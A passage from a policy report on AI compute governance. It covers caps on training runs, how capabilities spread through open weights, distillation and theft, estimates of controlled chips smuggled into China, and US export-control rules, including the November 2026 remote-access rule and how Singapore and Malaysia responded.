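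To assess a cap on training runs, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' projections to compare developers whose budgets grew with the frontier between 2017 and 2025 with a developer held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Compute needs halved about every seven months for the developers with growing budgets and about every 13 months for the capped developer. The Transformer alone accounts for most of the capped developer's gains, so without another discovery of that size its compute needs would fall even more slowly. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict AI research as well as training runs, partly because MIRI assumes that compute needs fall threefold each year. Forethought concludes that a cap would hold better than MIRI supposes and that the case for restricting research is weaker. It draws the opposite lesson for a regime that lets training runs keep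 growing, because algorithms that work better at scale are harder to overlook once everyone has that scale.

Past rates of progress also depend on the baseline used to measure them. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger modern models appears to improve by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, and not at all if it is an ordinary Transformer. A rate measured against an obsolete design may be a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for today's 10²⁶ task will fall.

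Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but not conclusive. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models means extending a trend by several orders of magnitude. They also left out post-training. In the year before Epoch AI's early 2026 assessment, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. Forethought suspects that reasoning training works poorly on small models, but it found no conclusive evidence.

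Threefold a year is a defensible planning figure for a regime that can revise its threshold every year or two. A treaty that fixed its threshold for five years would be relying on the lowest estimate in the table.

### Why the leaders usually get there first

The same progress that helps a defector also helps everyone with more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this with two functions:

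performance = *A*(*H*(investment))

*H* turns money into FLOP and improves with hardware. *A* turns FLOP into performance and improves with algorithms. As both improve, any given performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Any given investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by 2021 anyone spending $1,000 could train a much better model.

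If training efficiency tripled every year, a defector limited to 10²⁵ FLOP per run would match Grok 4, which took 50 times as much, after about three and a half years. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would by then be some 300 times the size of Grok 4's, and the defector would be further behind the newest models than when it started.

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to follow the same order, appearing first in the largest investors' models and spreading later. Leaders can widen the gap by spending more and keeping their methods secret. Epoch AI reached a similar view in 2026, judging that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not make up the whole difference, because the leaders can also copy the smaller companies' ideas and hire their researchers.

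Small, specialised models are an exception. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. They note that similar tools could help develop biological weapons. On the assumptions used above, one H100 delivers 10²⁰ FLOP in about three days, so limits on large training runs would not cover models of this size.

### When the lead protects other people

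A lead gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time. If a leading developer finds that its new model can break into computer networks, it can warn governments and use the model to find and repair weaknesses before anyone else has such a model. It can also run many more copies than a small rival. But the developer has to look for the danger first and then tell someone about it. Governments can use the time to tighten controls on other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment or made-to-order DNA.

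Using a more capable model for defence fails where attack is much easier than defence. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, someone develops a toxic agent with one model, and even a considerably better model may not find a cure. This defence also fails if nobody can control a model of a certain capability. The leader may recognise the problem and refuse to deploy its own version, but the means to build one continue to spread.

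The lead also shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and other programs could then catch up with the best. If some harmful task has a similar ceiling, the leader's advantage in that task will disappear however many chips it has.

A long pause has the same effect. Leaders who stop training no longer benefit from the performance effect, while the access effect keeps bringing more actors within reach of the level where the leaders stopped. A pause that covers only the leaders therefore lasts only until others reach that level. The findings on scale weaken this conclusion a little, since progress might slow once nobody is enlarging training runs.

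### Getting a capable model without training one

So far, we have assumed that the defector must train its own model. If it can obtain someone else's, the table of cluster sizes no longer applies.

The simplest way for a defector to get a model is to download one. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough chips can then run or modify the model. Pilz and colleagues point out that publication is irreversible and that the developer gives up all control over how the model is used.

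Open models are now close to the best closed ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reported that it ranked third on one leading index and called it clearly the strongest open model yet. General benchmarks do not measure cyber capabilities, so the release does not refute Amodei's estimate. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that open models trailed the best closed ones by three to six months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap repeatedly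 widens when one company makes an advance and narrows as the others work out how to reproduce it.

The defector limited to 10²⁵ FLOP needed three and a half years to match a leading model on its own. If others keep publishing weights, it only has to wait months for a model it can use. The shorter wait depends on the release policies of a few companies, and those policies change. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba had been leaning towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered.

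A second way is to train on another model's outputs, which is often called distillation. The defector asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimated from patchy evidence that distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. A model that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations to train might take 2 or 3 × 10²⁵.

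Larger copies retain more of the original model's ability. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, which scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on the same test, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Copies can also do well on the tests they were prepared for and worse elsewhere. Copying helps a developer catch up with the leader but not overtake it, and the leader can keep its best model private. Copying also doesn't explain every developer that catches up quickly, since Interconnects judged that copying American models had contributed at most a little to Kimi K3.

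The remaining way to get a model without training it is to steal one. Pilz and colleagues warned in 2023 that rival companies, states or major terrorist groups might break into a leading developer and steal its model weights. Unlike a downloader, a thief could get a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to release. The thief would do no training run that a registry could record or an inspector could find, and its supply of chips would limit only how many copies it could run.

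## How many controlled chips have reached China by smuggling?

Nobody has counted the controlled chips smuggled into China. The fullest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's, or roughly as much as xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out remote access to chips elsewhere.

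Chip smuggling into China grew quickly. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips would be smuggled into China that year, or at most a few thousand. CNAS (2023) believed the smugglers were independent entrepreneurs rather than state-backed networks, but expected larger operations to follow. Smuggling became more profitable when the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and again when it banned the H20 in April 2025.

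### What prosecutors and reporters have documented

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of that compute. The other ten involve between six and 10,000 chips each.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers built by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American manufacturer. According to the charges, the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and then on to China. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder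 who has since left the company's board, pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, had not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy, but no court has yet ruled on how many chips the conspirators moved. The March indictment explicitly placed only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. At the scheme's average price, that would be about 29,000 of the 141,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI infers from other passages of the indictment that at least half of the chips reached China.

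The Megaspeed figure rests on weaker evidence. Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, but the inventory gap does not show where those chips went. Epoch AI's model therefore uses a range from none of them reaching China to all of them.

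In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. They now need a licence for any American goods the export rules cover, and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with the controls. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is investigating whether the company broke local law, although the authorities had earlier released its former chief executive, Alice Huang, for lack of grounds to prosecute. Malaysia is looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware.

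On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, alongside Liaw and Chang. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors now allege that the three diverted servers partly for Megaspeed and its customers, and that Shao used other companies to hide who had placed the orders. Megaspeed is not a defendant in the case.

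This could affect the estimate, because in April Epoch AI treated the Supermicro buyer and Megaspeed as separate companies with different suppliers and added their chips together. If every missing Megaspeed chip had also been part of the Supermicro scheme, the documented total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000. An overlap that large seems unlikely, because the chips are missing from Megaspeed's own imports, whereas Shao's companies allegedly bought servers under other names.

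### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many controlled chips have been smuggled into China. The first, which it calls the diversion estimate, starts with the documented number of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. It lowers that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have probably found.

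The reduction is considerable. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, and assumes that reports in general are about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range leaves roughly 153,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. A simple division then shows how much depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the reduction |
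|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 310,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain number at random, and got a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The right-hand column covers almost the same range, so the detection rate alone can account for most of the uncertainty.

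Epoch AI assumed a median detection rate of 25%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, after looking at tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects authorities to detect more chip smuggling than drug smuggling because one arrest can expose years of earlier sales, even though the chips are long gone. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

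A single detection rate may also be misleading, since large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. Suppose investigators find 80% of the volume in schemes the size of Supermicro's and 10% in the rest. After the reduction, the total would be about 400,000, with more than half going through small operations. That is within Epoch AI's interval but well below its median.

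### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate instead starts with sellers in China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so vendors advertise and reporters can talk to them. The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

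Epoch AI estimated smuggling by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of using a vendor. Epoch AI put the vendors' share of smuggled chips at 82%, which raises the total in this example to about 146,000.

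The weak point is the number of chips per vendor, where the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom. The number of vendors is also less certain for 2025, because fewer reporters counted them and the market changed during the year. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China in roughly the three months after the H20 ban, $400 million worth through one seller. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 chips and a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

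Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Epoch AI notes that averaging skewed distributions like these raises the median and narrows the interval. This is why the combined median, 660,000, is closer to the resale estimate than to the diversion estimate, even though diversion had more weight. It also makes the final interval look somewhat more precise than the evidence behind it.

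### How other estimates compare

For 2024 alone, Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips had reached China, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Part of the evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the CNAS figure through 2025. Epoch AI converted all three estimates to H100-equivalents:

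| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's two-year total is 47% above ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but only 23% above it in number of chips. Much of the difference comes from the types of chip, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

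Trade statistics are more independent because they rely on neither indictments nor vendors. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade over 2024 and 2025. That amount would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in the Supermicro case, or 90,000 to 120,000 at black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times higher. These figures assume that every unmatched server held AI chips, but this one route could still plausibly account for between a seventh and a quarter of the median estimate. Adding the amount to the documented cases could count some servers twice.

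### Who enforces the controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences, investigates violations and imposes fines, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to run every American export control, about a thirteenth of the value of the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme. CNAS (2025) argued that the bureau needed more money, more secure facilities and more help from the intelligence agencies.

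BIS can send officers to see whether a buyer's goods are where they should be, which is called an end-use check. The Megaspeed investigation shows how slow the process can be. According to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), BIS opened the investigation in 2024 and carried out a check with Singaporean police in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Megaspeed was blacklisted 17 months after the check. Checks can also fail. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China. Counting servers would not reveal such a swap, which is one reason for the interest in chips that can confirm their own location.

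Prosecutions have become more frequent. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. One of the latest is the owner of a California technology company, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Taiwan indicted nine people in August, reportedly including an Nvidia manager (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). Singapore has brought charges over the purchase of 917 servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). The increase in cases may reflect more smuggling or better detection, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

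The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets severe maximum penalties: up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. The two departments reported an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, across export control cases of every kind.

Whether fines deter smugglers also depends on the detection rate. A smuggler who resells chips at 1.5 to 2 times the purchase price gains 50% to 100% of that price, before expenses. If authorities caught a quarter of shipments and always imposed the maximum civil fine of twice the purchase price, the expected fine would be 50% of that price. That would cancel the gain from reselling at 1.5 times the purchase price, but authorities would have to catch half of shipments to cancel the gain at 2 times. Prison and the loss of the goods add to the deterrent, but a shell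 company with no assets may never pay a fine.

Paying informants is one way to raise the detection rate, since employees of server makers, shippers and data centres may notice a suspicious order long before an inspector does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, proposed paying whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information helped collect. For a $140 million diversion fined at the maximum, the reward would be $28 million to $84 million. Because the reward depends on what the government collects, the scheme would work better against established companies than against shell companies.

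### Do the controls still bind?

Evidence now shows that controlled AI chips have been smuggled into China, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". People now disagree about whether the smuggling has defeated the controls.

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that controls suit chipmaking machines, which are heavy, few in number and hard to install, but cannot stop chips, which are made by the million and easy to hide. The documented cases support only part of this. Small consignments get through, but nearly all the known volume moved as servers in schemes worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Operations of that size need warehouses, invoices and cooperative staff, all of which investigators can find. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving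 Export Control Compliance* accordingly proposes certifying distributors and requiring approved shippers, although it also suggests that evasion is more common than most people suspect.

Prices are the best evidence that the controls still have an effect. Buyers have been paying up to twice the ordinary price for smuggled chips. If smugglers could easily meet Chinese demand, competition among them would push that price down. Legal chips cost even more per unit of speed. Before the 2025 ban, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, which together had the speed of only about 220,000 H100s. That is around $80,000 per H100-equivalent, against about $18,000 for the Supermicro servers, or $36,000 at double the price. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, which does not depend only on peak speed, but it shows that the controls raised the cost of compute in China and made smuggling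 profitable.

Domestic production has not filled the gap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei's 2026 output at only 4% of Nvidia's, even though it assumed that Huawei would make a third more AI chips that year than Epoch AI expects. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them.

The controls work as a way to preserve a lead, though much less well than they would without smuggling. The median estimate is that two years of smuggling brought China about a third as much compute as Google's TPU shipments added in the third quarter of 2026.

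The same estimate is more worrying if the aim is to keep every Chinese developer from training a frontier model. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 660,000 H100-equivalents working together could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks. The chips are almost certainly not in one cluster, since most of the orders that vendors described were for a few hundred chips. But a single customer with all the servers from the alleged Supermicro scheme could repeat the run in about 100 days, and the public evidence does not show how many customers shared those servers.

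## What happens when other countries do not apply the same export controls?

In a country that has not copied the American export controls on AI chips, a company can buy American-designed chips and rent them to Chinese developers without breaking local law. Few governments have copied them, and the United States has instead extended its own law to chips in other countries. It relies on those countries' need for American technology to make companies there comply.

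### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Governments used to build export controls mainly by agreement. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, keep a common list of sensitive goods that each agrees to control. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that such lists put exporters in different countries on an equal footing and make circumvention harder. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block a change. In October 2022 the United States acted alone, restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

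A control on shipments from American soil would have achieved little, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by applying American export law to certain goods made abroad with American software, technology or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. If a Chinese company orders an advanced AI chip from TSMC, for example, TSMC needs an American licence to send it to China, because its factories, like nearly all advanced chip factories, use American machines. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

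The rule can work without Taiwan's consent, but only if TSMC values American equipment and customers more than the forbidden sale. A firm that ignores the rule risks being put on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American suppliers. That threat is much weaker against a factory that already operates without American machines, and each use of it gives foreign firms another reason to look for non-American suppliers.

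### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The 2022 controls limited both a chip's speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections, which stayed within the limits. BIS changed its measure of performance in October 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the change as part of a package designed to close loopholes. BIS also began to require licences for exports to several dozen more countries from which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated.

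In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could have bought chips almost freely.
- Most other countries would have faced a limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with more for data centres that BIS had approved.
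- China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have received almost none.

The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This seems to have opened a gap in the older controls, and for about a year the United States may not have fully applied them. Feith (2026) explained in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee in favour of tighter controls, that the rule had absorbed the existing restrictions on Chinese companies abroad. Once enforcement stopped, a Chinese company still could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips into China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could buy servers full of them. BIS did not state publicly that such sales needed a licence until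 31 May 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could rent chips even without that gap. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if export rules barred sending those chips to China.

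*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, changed this. It took effect on 19 November 2026, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and adds two main controls.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US Commerce Department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in return for monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

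The other applies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

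Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. This makes chips comparable across number formats, since a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score either way. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s or about 330 B200s.

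At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and about fifty years to repeat Grok 4's training run. A single site at the threshold is therefore far too slow to be useful for training a frontier model from scratch. A developer could still use it for a good deal of other work, and could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than six weeks.

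Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions that make the control harder to avoid. Data centres that share their workloads over a network count as one. An American chip is still covered when it is inside a foreign server, however small its share of the server's value. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies access above the threshold. Operators that were already providing that much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

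BIS is using its control over chips to influence a service that it has never clearly had the power to regulate. An operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips therefore has a stronger reason to comply than one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. It was still before the Senate in June.

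### What the rule closes and leaves open

| Transaction | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to a non-American company in Malaysia | No licence needed for most buyers | Licence needed |
| Giving Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP from a data centre abroad | Lawful | Licence needed |
| Giving them less than that | Lawful | Lawful |
| Running a Chinese shop's or social network's recommendation system abroad | Lawful | Exempt |
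| Renting chips inside the United States to Chinese companies | Lawful | Apparently still lawful |

The last row follows from how BIS wrote the control. It covers exports and later transfers abroad, so it does not apply to a chip that stays in Virginia. The government can watch an American data centre more easily than a foreign one, but the Chinese customer gets the same computing power from either.

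The exemption for recommendation systems creates a different difficulty because these systems can run on the same chips that train language models. Counting a customer's chips therefore won't show whether the customer is keeping to the exempt use. The rule mostly leaves companies to investigate how their own customers use the chips.

The threshold could also miss a customer that rents a modest amount of computing power from each of several unconnected operators. Spreading a training run over many small sites is slow and difficult, so this matters less for frontier training than for experiments and running finished models. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important subjects in the public comments.

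The new rule also narrows the route in which a Chinese company designs a chip and has a foreign factory make it. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless the manufacturer or packager can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. However, rescinding the Diffusion Rule removes its control on model weights. The government can still act in individual cases, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

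### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Both governments chose to cooperate. On 17 November Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use American chips (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). By the next morning the two governments had agreed to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

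Malaysia had not adopted the American export controls on AI chips, but its government helped apply them. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the controls. He also asked Washington to clarify the licence requirements and how they affected services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). When the United States then blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, his ministry had Malaysia's investment agency tell operators not to host or serve any of the seven.

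Malaysia had good reasons to cooperate. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion). The United States was the largest foreign investor, at about 60 billion ringgit across all sectors, compared with about 38 billion from China. According to the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under American export law.

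Cooperation may still be expensive for Malaysia. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half the capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never materialise. That is one person's guess, but the risk of such losses might make a host government prefer not to look too closely at who uses a data centre. Public promises made within days of the rule are weak evidence of how thoroughly officials will check.

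### When the United States makes exceptions

A government that asks others to give up sales must also give up its own, and the United States has done so inconsistently. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

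BIS put this policy into a rule in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. Chips qualify if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but the B200, at about 36,000 TPP, exceeds the first. The text in the Federal Register also caps sales of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users.

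If Nvidia sold 200,000 H200s in the United States, for example, this limit would allow it to sell 100,000 to China. Those chips would have about 130 times the computing power at which a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese customers. Both cases require a licence, so the rules do not contradict each other outright, but a Malaysian official could reasonably wonder why the United States treats the smaller quantity as a threat.

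The change of policy affected China's compute less than one might expect, at least at first. Feith testified that China had received no H200s as of April 2026. He attributed this partly to restrictive licensing and perhaps also to resistance from Beijing, which may want Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips.

If the American controls are open to negotiation, a Dutch or Japanese government will find it harder to explain to its own companies why they should lose business, however many chips Nvidia sells. CSIS argues that export controls used to change only in response to security concerns and were not traded in negotiations. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, was handled differently. Feith reports that the administration shelved it after China threatened retaliation, and a notice in the Federal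 Register (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November. China, the target of the controls, had found that it could bargain directly with the United States, their sponsor, instead of persuading another member to defect.

### The gap in chipmaking equipment

The United States most needs other governments' help with controls on chipmaking equipment, because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that American firms cannot replace. Feith's clearest example of a successful control is the one on EUV lithography machines, without which China cannot make the most advanced chips at scale. The United States has worked with the Netherlands on this control since 2019, and the Dutch government applied it to the key supplier, a Dutch company.

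The Netherlands and Japan restricted some less advanced machines in 2023. In December 2024, the United States extended its controls on foreign-made equipment through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the package offered exemptions to countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopted similar controls, so in effect an ally could write its own rules or have American ones applied to its companies.

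South Korea and Taiwan did not get the same exemption. The December 2024 package also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which mainly affected the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies have memory factories in China that depend on American equipment. In 2025 the United States replaced their standing permission to import that equipment with yearly approvals, which gave Washington a regular opportunity to apply pressure.

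Allied controls still do not match the American ones. Feith testified that China continues to buy enormous amounts of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American companies that export from plants abroad. He also wants allies to stop supplying components and servicing. The machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing, unlike a ban on new sales, could affect equipment that China already owns.

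If an American company stops selling a machine to China and a Japanese competitor supplies a similar one, China loses little and the American company loses revenue that pays for its research. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the controls will cripple American equipment makers, and cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found significant costs to the firms the policy is meant to protect. Supporters and critics of the controls can agree that this substitution is a problem, but supporters want allies to restrict more and critics want the United States to restrict less.

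The MATCH Act would press allies to align their equipment controls with American ones and, if they did not, use American law to restrict foreign products that rely on American technology. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, in June 2026, but *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026) reported that tension over the bill remained. Forcing an ally to comply could close the gap in controls in the short run but make that ally less willing to cooperate voluntarily next time.

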